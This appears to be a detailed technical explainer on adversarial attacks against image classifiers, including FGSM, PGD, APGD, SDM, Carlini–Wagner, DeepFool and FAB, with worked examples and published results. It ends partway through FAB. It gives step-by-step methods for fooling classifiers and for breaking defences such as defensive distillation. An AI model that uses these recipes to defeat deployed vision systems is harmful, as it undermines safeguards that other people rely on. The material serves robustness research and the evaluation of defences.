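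In each experiment, people chose the same version as the networks more often than the 50% expected from guessing, by an average of roughly 3 to 7 percentage points. The bias grew with the perturbation budget. At 2/255, participants' choices in the cat-or-truck design matched the attack on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network not used to make the perturbations.

A change of two brightness steps can therefore influence people's choices, so a perturbation can affect human vision even at budgets well below 8/255. But when Veerabadran and colleagues asked participants to classify a single image, the participants made relatively few errors even at 16/255. The paired task is much more sensitive because both versions show the same object, so a very slight impression can decide the answer.

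The size of the effect also depended on the attacked network, even when the L-infinity budget was the same. At 16/255, people compared perturbations from a convolutional network, which applies small filters across the image, with perturbations from a self-attention network, which can directly relate distant parts of the image. They chose the self-attention version 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. Those perturbations contained stronger edges, and people's preferences correlated weakly with edge strength.

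Other evidence for shared human and machine perception is less convincing. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can anticipate the labels machines give to such images, but its images included television static and collages as well as altered photographs. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement was weak, varied widely, and fell to near chance after controls for the choice of images and answer options. The alternating question in the 2023 study addresses some of these concerns, though the remaining bias is small.

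### Visible changes that leave the subject alone

Some attacks do not keep the perturbation small and try only to keep the main subject recognisable. In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) use an image generator to rebuild the background around a subject and add a second object, called the carrier, that carries part of the adversarial change. For example, they add a minivan to the scene to make a classifier label a cat as an ambulance.

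Three annotators judged each of 5,400 attacked images without knowing how the researchers had made it. They chose the primary subject from four options: the true subject, the attacker's target and two unrelated classes. The majority picked the true subject in 5,398 cases, or 99.96%.

This tests which object dominates the picture. An annotator could see the minivan plainly and still answer "cat", so the result doesn't show whether the change is visible. The images also included failed attacks; one of the three methods made the attacked network output the target label in only 28% to 74% of cases, depending on the carrier. In a third of the images, the carrier was meant to be a real instance of the target class, such as a castle behind a teapot. A network that answers "castle" there has named a less prominent object that is actually in the picture, which is a milder error than reporting a castle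 where there is none.

### A single changed pixel

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) lets the attacker change only one pixel, less than 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image. But this L0 constraint limits only the number of pixels changed, not the new colour, and a bright dot on a dark, smooth background is easy to spot.

Whether people notice a changed pixel also depends on the image's size in pixels. Elsayed and colleagues showed their pictures 15.24 cm wide. At that width, each pixel would be nearly 5 mm across in a 32-pixel-wide image and about 0.7 mm across in a 224-pixel-wide photograph.

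An average similarity score can stay high despite a one-pixel change. A CIFAR-10 image has 625 overlapping SSIM windows of 8 by 8 pixels, and at most 64 of them contain the changed pixel. Even if the score fell to zero in all 64, the average would still be about 0.90.

There is little direct evidence from people. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes one-pixel changes as imperceptible, but it also reports an 81% human detection rate for OPA2D, a system that combines a one-pixel attack with a detector and a defence. Elsewhere the review calls the same figure "recognition" and lists OPA2D's attacks as imperceptible to humans, so it is unclear what the participants did. If they spotted 81% of the altered images, interpreting that figure requires knowing how often they also flagged unaltered ones.

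Other results in the review suggest that visibility is a problem for the attacker. OPA2D reduced the colour distance between the changed pixel and the original by 20%, which would be unnecessary if nobody could see the change. In an attack on breast-cancer tissue images, the changed pixels were commonly yellow, white or black, and yellow especially stands out against the pinks and purples of stained tissue.

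## Gradient attacks within a fixed limit on the change

Under an L-infinity limit, an attacker can change each pixel value by at most ε. A white-box attacker uses the gradient to decide whether to raise or lower each value. A one-pixel attack, by contrast, can change its pixel to any colour.

### The best single step

Let g be the gradient of the loss at the clean image x, with one entry gᵢ for each pixel value. Close to x, the loss is almost a linear function of the perturbation:

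L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Each term contains only one δᵢ, so the attacker can choose every change separately. As with the weights of a linear classifier, the best choice is +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. This gives the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε × sign(g)

If the loss were linear, no other perturbation within the limit would raise it more. The method needs one gradient calculation per image. The attacker then sets any pixel value below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1.

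For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the method is exact because the loss depends on a single weighted sum of the pixels. The perturbation that moves this sum furthest toward the wrong class also raises the loss most. With more classes, one perturbation usually can't line up with the weights of every class at once, and with a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes.

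Goodfellow and colleagues reported these results in 2014:

| Classifier | Budget | Error rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax classifier, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The figures are mainly of historical interest. A limit of 0.25 lets each pixel change by about 64 brightness levels, which is tolerable on MNIST only because the digits are nearly pure black and white. The CIFAR-10 limit applies to rescaled images, so it is not comparable with the 8/255 used today. None of the three classifiers had any defence against attacks.

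Carlini and Wagner stress that the single-step method was meant to be fast, not optimal. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. A budget of 2/255 halved the accuracy of Inception v3, a standard ImageNet network, but accuracy then stayed at about the same level as the budget rose to 32/255. This shows the method's weakness, because a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, and a good attack should use the extra room to lower accuracy further.

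### Where one large step misses

A classifier with two pixel values and two classes is enough to show why. Suppose its scores are

cat = 2.3 + 2 × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.1)
dog = 3x₁ + x₂

The clean image is (0.5, 0.5), its correct label is "cat", and each value may change by at most 0.2. At this point the max term is zero, so cat leads by 2.3 − 2.0 = 0.3. Raising x₁ cuts the lead at a rate of 3, and raising x₂ cuts it at a rate of 1. With two classes, cutting the lead raises the cross-entropy loss, so the fast gradient sign method raises both values by 0.2. On a linear estimate, the lead should fall by 0.2 × (3 + 1) = 0.8, well over the 0.3 needed to reach the decision boundary.

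It falls by only 0.2. Once x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.1, the cat score also starts to rise, and the label at (0.7, 0.7) is still "cat".

The attacker can also take steps of 0.1 and recalculate the gradient each time. The first step leads to (0.6, 0.6), where the max term is active. Raising x₁ still cuts the lead, at a rate of 1, but raising x₂ now increases it. The second step therefore raises x₁ and lowers x₂, and the label changes to "dog". A third step in the same direction would reach (0.8, 0.4), which is outside the budget, so the attacker reduces x₁ to 0.7.

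| Image | x₁, x₂ | Cat score | Dog score | Cat's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.5, 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| One step of 0.2 | 0.7, 0.7 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| First step of 0.1 | 0.6, 0.6 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Second step of 0.1 | 0.7, 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 | −0.1 |
| Third step of 0.1 | 0.7, 0.4 | 2.3 | 2.5 | −0.2 |

No image within the budget gives cat a lower lead than −0.2, so in this case three small steps find the best possible attack.

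### The iterated method and the photograph test

Kurakin and colleagues' "basic iterative method" does this to real images. It starts at the clean image and repeats

x ← clip(x + α × sign(g))

where g is the gradient at the current image and clip returns each value to within ε of the original and to the valid range. They set α to one brightness step and used 1.25ε steps, or ε + 4 if that was fewer. That means 10 steps for a budget of 8/255 and 20 for 16/255, enough to reach the edge of the budget. On ImageNet it beat the single step at budgets below 48/255 and did less visible damage to the picture.

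They also tested whether the perturbations would still work in photographs of printed images. They printed clean and attacked images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone held roughly straight in ordinary indoor light, and used QR codes in the corners to crop the photos automatically. Each condition used 102 images. Besides the one-step and basic iterative methods, they tried an iterative attack aimed at the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

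The destruction rate in the table below is the share of attacked images that the network classified correctly again after they were printed and photographed. It counts only images that the network classified correctly when clean and wrongly after the attack.

| Attack, budget 16/255 | Accuracy on the files | Accuracy on the photographs | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
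| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Iterated, least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The attack that was strongest on the digital files was the weakest once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterated attacks rely on fine adjustments between pixels, which printing and photographing disturb. When they used only attacked images that the classifier got wrong with at least 80% confidence, the destruction rates rose to 60.0% and 87.5% for the two iterated methods but fell to 5.1% for the one-step method. In separate digital tests, changes in brightness and contrast did little harm to the perturbations, but blur, noise and JPEG compression could destroy 80% to 90% of those from iterated attacks.

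Photography alone also lowers accuracy somewhat. In the one-step experiment, the network classified 85.3% of the clean files correctly and 79.8% of their photographs. With only 102 images per condition, differences of a few percentage points between rows mean little, but the gap between 12.5% and 72.2% is far too large to be due to chance.

Simple attacks did worse in a later repeat, *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), where printing destroyed the perturbations from both one-step and iterated attacks at budgets of 2/255 to 16/255. The attacks worked again, often reducing accuracy to zero, when the researchers calculated the loss from the network's output on the photographed print. The test used only six images, so it is better evidence that modelling the printer helps than that plain perturbations never survive printing.

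### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the iterated method into the standard test of a network's robustness. They called it projected gradient descent (PGD), although the attacker climbs the loss. It works as follows:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel value of the clean image.
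2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the budget. For L-infinity, this means cutting any change larger than ε down to ε. For L2, it means shrinking the whole perturbation until its length is ε.
5. Clip every value to the range from 0 to 1. The clean image is already in that range, so clipping never takes the result further from it.
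6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times.
7. Restart from a new random point if there is computing time left, and count the attack as successful if any run changes the label.

The random start is the main difference from Kurakin's method. The gradient at the clean image may be misleading, as it was for x₂ in the small example, and a search that starts elsewhere may still succeed.

On CIFAR-10, with the usual budget of 8/255, Mądry and colleagues took PGD steps of 2/255. Their adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% after the one-step attack, 50.0% after seven PGD steps and 45.8% after 20. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, accuracy was 95.6% after one step, 93.2% after 40 and 91.8% after 100. Running the 100 steps from 20 random starts lowered it to 89.3%. Testing with only the one-step attack would have made both networks look considerably more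 robust than they were.

Even a thorough gradient search can miss the highest loss, because the loss has many separate peaks. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at different perturbations, typically about 90° apart, but with very similar losses. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack based only on gradients of the loss would find much higher peaks.

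The conjecture held up fairly well for their own network. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked that network with four methods, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from the reported 47.0% to 44.0%. The conjecture is less safe as a general rule. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) describes a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy under attack fell only from 57.4% to 57.2% when the attack had 100 steps. Marius Mosbach added 1,000 restarts and reduced the accuracy to 52.9%. He used a sample of 1,000 images, so a point or two of that drop could be chance.

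Reaching that result with restarts takes 100,000 gradient calculations per image. Croce and Hein reduced the accuracy of what is evidently the same network to 54.9% on the full test set with only 900 calculations per image, by aiming at nine different wrong labels in turn.

### Losses that keep a usable gradient

PGD can also fail because the loss gives it nothing to follow. Write ∇zᵢ for the gradient of class i's score. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

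−(1 − p_y) × ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ × ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i

When the network is very confident, p_y is close to 1 and every pᵢ is close to 0, so all the terms are tiny. Because the attacker uses only the signs, this is a problem only when rounding turns terms into zeros. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, p_y rounds to exactly 1 when the correct class leads by more than about 17, which makes the first term zero. The other terms shrink exponentially as the lead grows and become zero at leads of around 100.

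A network can give its top class a large lead in score without being harder to fool. Multiplying all its scores by 100 leaves every predicted label unchanged, so the same adversarial perturbations still work, but an attack that uses the gradient of cross-entropy may no longer find them. This is a form of gradient masking, in which the gradients are useless to the attacker although the network is still vulnerable. Croce and Hein found it in a published CIFAR-10 defence with a clean accuracy of 81.3%. An attack using cross-entropy left accuracy at 79.7%, and almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the scores by a constant made ordinary PGD far more effective.

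An earlier method divided the scores by the gap between the two highest, so that the new gap was always 1, a value its designers had found by trial. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead derives the gap that minimises the worst possible rounding error relative to the part of the gradient that matters. For an attack that has not yet succeeded on a two-class network, this gap is about 1.28, close to the earlier value of 1.

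Another solution is to leave out the probabilities. The margin loss is the score margin with its sign reversed, so that the attacker raises it:

margin loss = max zᵢ − z_y, over the wrong classes i

Its gradient is the difference between two score gradients and does not fade as confidence grows. But the loss still depends on the scale of the scores, and an extreme scale could in principle cause numerical trouble again. Croce and Hein therefore divided it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores to get the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

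DLR = (max zᵢ − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest of all the scores, so the loss requires at least three classes. The earlier example, with scores of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for frog, shows how the three losses respond to a change of scale:

| Loss for "cat" | Scores 4, 2, 1 | Scores 400, 200, 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.17 | about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to 0 |
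| Margin loss | −2 | −200 |
| DLR | −0.67 | −0.67 |

On the CIFAR-10 defence with vanishing gradients, an attack using DLR reduced accuracy to 44.5%. Across 43 networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks, the best setting of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy, 50.4% with the margin loss and 50.5% with DLR. On individual networks, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR but never more than 5 points better. For networks trained against L2 attacks, the choice of loss made little difference.

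### APGD

The other setting that can weaken PGD is the step size α. Large steps repeatedly overshoot the maxima of the loss, and small ones may never get far from the starting point. Croce and Hein observed that with a fixed step size the loss usually stops rising after a few iterations, so running the attack for longer helps little.

Their Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts the step during the run. The user chooses only the number of iterations. The first step size is 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole allowed range. APGD then checks its progress at fixed points, which in a run of 100 iterations come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint it halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

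- Fewer than 75% of the iterations since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the image with the highest loss so far and continues from there. It therefore explores the allowed range widely early in the run and refines the best candidate later. Each update also includes a quarter of the previous movement, a form of momentum that steadies the large early steps.

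Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum). APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of the 43 networks with the cross-entropy loss, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with the DLR loss. When it did worse, it was mostly on networks with masked gradients, where a constant step of 2ε worked best.

On average, APGD lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points more than the best overall PGD setting with cross-entropy and 1.9 points more with DLR, whereas switching PGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowered it by 4.4 points. However, that PGD setting was chosen after seeing all the results. Someone testing a new defence with PGD would have to guess the step size or spend time tuning it, which APGD makes unnecessary.

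### SDM

Even when its gradient is usable, cross-entropy can be higher for a failed attack than for a successful one. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two perturbed versions of one CIFAR-10 image. In the first, the correct label has a probability of 30.3% and the best wrong label 20.2%, so the attack has failed, with a loss of 1.196. In the second, the correct label has 34.7% and a wrong label 57.5%, so the attack has succeeded, although the loss is only 1.057. Cross-entropy depends only on the correct label's probability, so it is higher for the first image, where the remaining probability is spread over too many wrong labels for any of them to overtake the correct one.

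A natural remedy is to maximise the gap between the probability of the most likely wrong label and that of the correct label. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) start some runs by only raising the wrong label's probability and others by only lowering the correct label's, then switch to maximising the full gap. On 29 leading robust networks, they report consistently better results than with earlier single attacks, including those that use cross-entropy, the margin loss or DLR.

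Liu and colleagues argue that maximising the gap directly tends to get stuck, because its two aims partly conflict. Their attack, Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), splits the work into five stages and usually repeats them in several cycles. A run of 500 steps has four cycles, with 25 steps per stage. Stage 1 only lowers the correct label's probability, p_y. In stages 2 to 5, if p_max is the best wrong label's probability and p₍ₙ₎ the nth-highest of all the probabilities, the loss for an image that still has its correct label is essentially

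(p_max − p_y) / (p_max − p₍ₙ₎)

The numerator is negative until the attack succeeds, so the loss rises when the gap narrows or when the denominator grows. In stage 3 the attack therefore pushes down the third-highest probability, in stage 4 the fourth-highest and in stage 5 the fifth, which leaves more for the leading wrong label. In stage 2, however, the second-highest probability belongs to the leading wrong label itself, so the denominator is just a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the step only narrows the gap. The sign step, projection and clipping are the same as in PGD.

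Liu and colleagues compared the attacks at 500 steps per image, which APGD spent on ten runs of 50. The target was a ResNet-34 network trained on CIFAR-10 with four kinds of adversarial training, and the budget was 8/255. The numbers are success rates, here meaning the share of all test images that the network labels wrongly after the attack:

| Attack | Standard adversarial training | MART | HAT | LOAT | Average |
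|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | 57.3% | 49.4% | 47.7% | 46.0% | 50.1% |
| PGD with a margin loss | 56.3% | 53.7% | 50.6% | 49.3% | 52.5% |
| SDM | 58.8% | 54.4% | 52.9% | 51.0% | 54.3% |

SDM's average gain over APGD is 4.2 points here and ranges from 3.9 to 4.6 points across the two networks and three datasets tested with this budget. The average gain is 1.2 points on six ImageNet networks with 100 steps. An SDM step and an APGD step take nearly the same amount of computation, although in timing tests the SDM step took between 3% less and 19% more time, depending on the dataset and the number of images processed together.

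The four-point gain probably overstates SDM's improvement over APGD at its best. The 2026 paper does not name the loss that APGD used, but APGD's results are close to those of PGD with cross-entropy, and the older margin loss beats APGD on three of the four defences in the table. SDM leads that margin attack by an average of only 1.8 points. In the first version of the work, *Sequential Difference Maximization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), SDM at 1,000 steps beat APGD by 2.8 points when APGD used cross-entropy and by 1.6 when it used DLR, and the smaller figure is the fairer measure of what SDM adds.

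On CIFAR-10, APGD did slightly better than SDM at budgets of 16/255 and above, for instance by 92.9% to 92.6%. SDM also goes back to using probabilities, so a network with hugely inflated scores could cause the same rounding problem as with cross-entropy. SDM has more settings than APGD, and Liu and colleagues chose the numbers of cycles, stages and steps by trial on some of the same networks and defences used in the comparison. They acknowledge that new networks or datasets may need different values. The choice changed the results by up to five points in a run of 10 steps, but by less than a tenth of a point in a run of 50.

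## Targeted attacks and the search for the smallest change

An attacker who wants the classifier to output a particular wrong label t lowers the loss for t instead of raising the loss for the correct label. In PGD, this changes only the sign of the gradient step and the label used in the loss. A targeted attack is harder because t has to outscore every other class, while an untargeted attack succeeds as soon as any wrong class outscores the correct one.

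### Why a chosen label takes a larger change

A classifier with two pixel values and three classes shows the difference. Suppose its scores are

cat = 4
dog = 2.5x₁ + 1.75
frog = 8x₁ + 6x₂ − 5

At the clean image (0.5, 0.5), the scores are 4 for cat, 3 for dog and 2 for frog. An untargeted attacker can move the image just past (0.66, 0.62), where the frog and cat scores are equal.

An attacker who needs the label "dog" must move x₁ to 0.9, where dog's score equals cat's. But at (0.9, 0.5) frog scores higher, at 5.2, so the label is "frog". The attacker must also lower x₂ to 0.3 to keep frog's score from exceeding dog's.

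| Image | x₁, x₂ | Cat | Dog | Frog | L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.5, 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Nearest boundary | 0.66, 0.62 | 4 | 3.4 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Dog level with cat | 0.9, 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 5.2 | 0.40 |
| Edge of the "dog" region | 0.9, 0.3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.45 |

The targeted change is more than twice as large, although dog started with a higher score than frog. Dog's region is further away, and frog's region lies on the direct path to it.

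The gap between untargeted and targeted attacks can be much wider with 1,000 classes. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, so an untargeted attack on a photograph of a dog may only have to reach a similar breed. A random target is more likely to be something unrelated, such as a teapot or a castle. When Carlini and Wagner tested the fast gradient sign method on ImageNet with the best budget for each image, it always produced some wrong label but reached a random target only 2% of the time. The iterated version, which can adjust its direction after each step, reached 99% of random targets.

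### L-BFGS

Szegedy and colleagues posed their 2013 attack as a targeted, smallest-change problem. A gradient search can't work directly with the condition "the label must be t", because the label jumps from one class to another. They replaced the condition with a penalty:

minimise c × size(δ) + L(f(x + δ), t), subject to 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

The constant c sets the penalty on the size of the change. If c is too high, the best solution barely changes the image and the label stays the same. If it is too low, the attack reaches the target but changes the image more than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues therefore solved the problem repeatedly with different values of c. They describe looking for the smallest c that works, but because c multiplies the size of the change here, the largest c that works should give the smallest change.

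For each c, they used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that chooses its steps using the function's curvature, which it estimates from the last few gradients. Their version also keeps every pixel value within its limits. The result is an approximation because a network's loss can have separate dips where the search gets stuck. If the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips), the method would find the exact answer.

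### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner kept the penalty and changed almost everything else. Their L2 attack solves

minimise (length of δ)² + c × max(M, −κ), where M = max zᵢ − z_t, over all classes i other than t

M is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target class's logit. If the logits are 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for frog, and the target is frog, M is 3. It reaches zero when frog's logit equals the highest of the others.

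The confidence parameter κ (kappa) sets how large a lead the attack seeks for the target class. With κ = 0, the second term stops falling once the target's score matches the highest other score, and only a smaller change can improve the result. With κ = 5, the term keeps falling until frog leads by 5. If there were only one other class, that lead would give frog a probability of at least 99%. The larger lead requires a larger change to the image but makes the wrong label harder to dislodge.

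Carlini and Wagner chose the logit margin after comparing seven losses on MNIST. With random targets, it always succeeded, with an average distortion of 3.47. Cross-entropy, which most earlier work had used, also always succeeded, but with an average distortion of 4.35. Three losses built from probabilities succeeded only 44% to 55% of the time. According to Carlini and Wagner, the target's probability hardly changes near the clean image, so the search needs a huge c to start moving. Closer to the boundary the gradient becomes far steeper, by a factor of about half a million in one of their measurements, and with the same c the search then does little to keep the change small.

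To keep every pixel value valid, they search over a new variable w for each one:

x + δ = (tanh(w) + 1) / 2

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so w can take any value and the pixel still stays between 0 and 1. A w of 0 gives 0.5, and a w of 2 gives 0.98. The attack could therefore use Adam, an optimiser that carries momentum from one step to the next, without clipping the image, which would disturb that momentum. The new variable is mainly a convenience, since clipping after each step gave a distortion of 3.41, which was no worse.

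The attacker still has to choose c, which here multiplies the loss rather than the size of the change, so the smallest c that works should give the smallest change. On MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely succeeded, while values above 1 always did but gave larger changes. Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest successful c by repeatedly narrowing a range. In 70% of cases, the resulting change was within 5% of the best they could get with any c, and in 98% it was within 30%. The search takes a lot of computation. In the comparison of losses, they tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 gradient calculations per attack. They then rounded the pixel values to whole brightness steps and, where rounding made the attack fail, repaired it by adjusting one value at a time.

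The L-infinity version needs a different size term because that norm measures only the largest change. Its gradient is zero for all the others, so the search can swing back and forth between two pixel values. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold, and lower the threshold by a tenth whenever all the changes are below it. They also built a version that limits the number of pixels changed.

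### Easy and hard targets

Carlini and Wagner ran each attack in three ways. The best case tries the wrong labels and keeps the easiest one, the average case picks one at random, and the worst case keeps the hardest. Every attack reached its target, with these average sizes:

| Target | MNIST, L2 | CIFAR-10, L2 | ImageNet, L2 | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | ImageNet, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
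| Easiest | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.0092 | 0.004 |
| Random | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| Hardest | 2.60 | 0.51 | 2.22 | 0.019 | 0.01 |

For ImageNet, they write that they took the easiest and hardest of 100 random targets, but they label the results "untargeted" and "least likely", so it is unclear which they measured. Either way, the hardest targets needed about seven times the L2 change of the easiest. Even the larger change, with a length of 2.22, means a typical change of only about one brightness step when spread over the 268,203 values of a 299 by 299 colour photograph.

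Carlini and Wagner say they can give an ImageNet picture any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, which changes its brightness by one step. Their averages do not quite support this, because 0.006 and 0.01 correspond to 1.5 and 2.6 steps. Their attack also did not always find the smallest change, since the iterated sign method found slightly smaller L-infinity changes for the easiest targets on CIFAR-10 (0.0078 against 0.0092).

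### Defensive distillation

The attack's best-known success was against defensive distillation, a defence that had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The defender divides the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
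2. Record the probabilities that it gives for the training images. A handwritten 7 might get 80% for "7" and 20% for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same size on these probabilities, at the same temperature.
4. Use the second network at a temperature of 1.

The recorded probabilities were meant to teach the second network how classes resemble one another and keep it from overfitting. But the attacks failed mainly because of a side effect on the logits. To give confident answers at a temperature of 100, the second network has to learn logits about 100 times as large. In Carlini and Wagner's test, the absolute values of the logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. At a temperature of 1, logits this large make the gradient of cross-entropy round to zero, which causes gradient masking.

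In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method. That same month, Carlini and Wagner broke it on MNIST in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They modified a standard attack by shrinking the logits before the softmax and making two other minor changes. This got the label they wanted for 96.4% of images by changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

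Carlini and Wagner's newer attacks use the logits directly and need no such repair. They succeeded on every image against networks distilled at a temperature of 100. For random targets, distillation raised the average L2 change from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That understates distillation's effect on CIFAR-10, where the change nearly doubled, but a change of 0.60 spread evenly over the image is still less than three brightness steps per value.

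They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. An older attack that changes a few pixels at a time succeeded less often as the temperature rose, just as the defence's designers had reported. The distance that the new L2 attack needed had almost no correlation with the temperature (−0.05). The fast gradient sign method still failed even after they divided the logits by the temperature, and they could not explain why.

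The confidence parameter κ also let Carlini and Wagner attack the distilled network without using its gradients. They generated adversarial images against an ordinary MNIST network and tried them on the distilled one. With κ = 40, nearly all of the images fooled it. A κ of about 20 was enough when both networks were ordinary.

### Choosing a label or a guide image

Attacking a random target class measures how hard a typical label is to reach, but finding the hardest label requires attacking every class in turn. Kurakin and colleagues instead target the class with the lowest predicted probability, which takes less computation because choosing it requires running the classifier only once, on the clean image. That class usually has little to do with the picture, so the attack avoids trivial errors such as confusing two breeds of dog.

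The least likely class is not always the hardest to reach, however. In the three-class example, frog has the lowest score but is the nearest wrong label, because its score rises so steeply. Kurakin and colleagues measured how often the network still gave the correct label, so the accuracy of 1.0% they reported on the digital files doesn't show that the attack usually produced the least likely class.

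Sabour and colleagues proposed in 2015 that the attacker should choose an image instead of a label. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) gives the method as an optimisation problem. The attacker has a source image x and a guide image g, and picks one hidden layer of the network. If φ is the activity of that layer, the problem is

minimise (length of φ(x + δ) − φ(g))², subject to an L-infinity limit on δ

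The altered picture still looks like the source, but its activity at this layer resembles the guide's. If the match were perfect and the later layers received only this layer's activity, the network would give both images the same output. The attacker therefore doesn't have to specify a label. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Sabour and colleagues also converted the matched activity back into pictures, which looked like the guide image.

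Matching a whole layer is more demanding than producing a wrong label, because thousands of activations may have to agree, while a targeted attack only needs the target class to have the highest score. However, layer matching can work on systems that have no fixed list of classes, such as face recognition that compares the internal representations of two photographs. Ilyas and colleagues used almost the same procedure, without the limit on the change, to rebuild the CIFAR-10 training images around robust features.

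### DeepFool step by step

If any wrong label will do, the attacker can head for whichever boundary is nearest. DeepFool estimates where that is by treating the network as linear around the current image:

1. Calculate the score of every class and the gradient of each score.
2. For each wrong class, divide the original class's lead by the length of the difference between the two gradients. This is the estimated L2 distance to the boundary.
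3. Choose the class k with the smallest distance.
4. Move the image straight to that boundary by adding (lead / length²) × (gradient of z_k − gradient of z_c), where c is the original class.
5. If the label has not changed, go back to the first step.

A step that ends exactly on the boundary leaves a tie, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total perturbation by 1.02 to cross it.

In the three-class example, the gradient of dog's score minus that of cat's is (2.5, 0), with a length of 2.5. For frog the difference is (8, 6), with a length of 10. Cat leads dog by 1 and frog by 2, so the distances are 1/2.5 = 0.4 and 2/10 = 0.2, and DeepFool heads for frog:

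δ = (2 / 10²) × (8, 6) = (0.16, 0.12)

This leads to (0.66, 0.62), where cat and frog both score 4. The extra 2% takes the image to about (0.663, 0.622), where frog scores 4.04 and the label changes. One step reaches the boundary exactly here because the classifier is linear. Deep networks usually needed fewer than three steps.

DeepFool was much faster than L-BFGS and found smaller perturbations. On a small CIFAR-10 network, its perturbations averaged 3.0% of the image's L2 length and took 0.22 seconds each on a 2015 laptop. L-BFGS perturbations averaged 3.9% and took more than seven seconds. The fast gradient sign method took 0.05 seconds, but its perturbations averaged 13% when made large enough to fool 90% of the images.

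DeepFool can't target a chosen label, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) points out. It also stops at the first wrong label it reaches, without checking whether a smaller change would work. When aimed at the easiest target labels on ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average L2 change of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool.

### FAB

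The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) keeps DeepFool's estimate of the boundary but continues after the first success. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, made three main changes:

- At each step, FAB finds the nearest valid point on the estimated boundary twice, once from the current image and once from the original. It then mixes the two points, giving the second a weight of at most 10%. This keeps the search from drifting away from the original.
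- Whenever the label is wrong, FAB moves the image a tenth of the way back towards the original and carries on from there.
- At the end, it makes three quick attempts to find a closer point on the straight line between the best adversarial image and the original.

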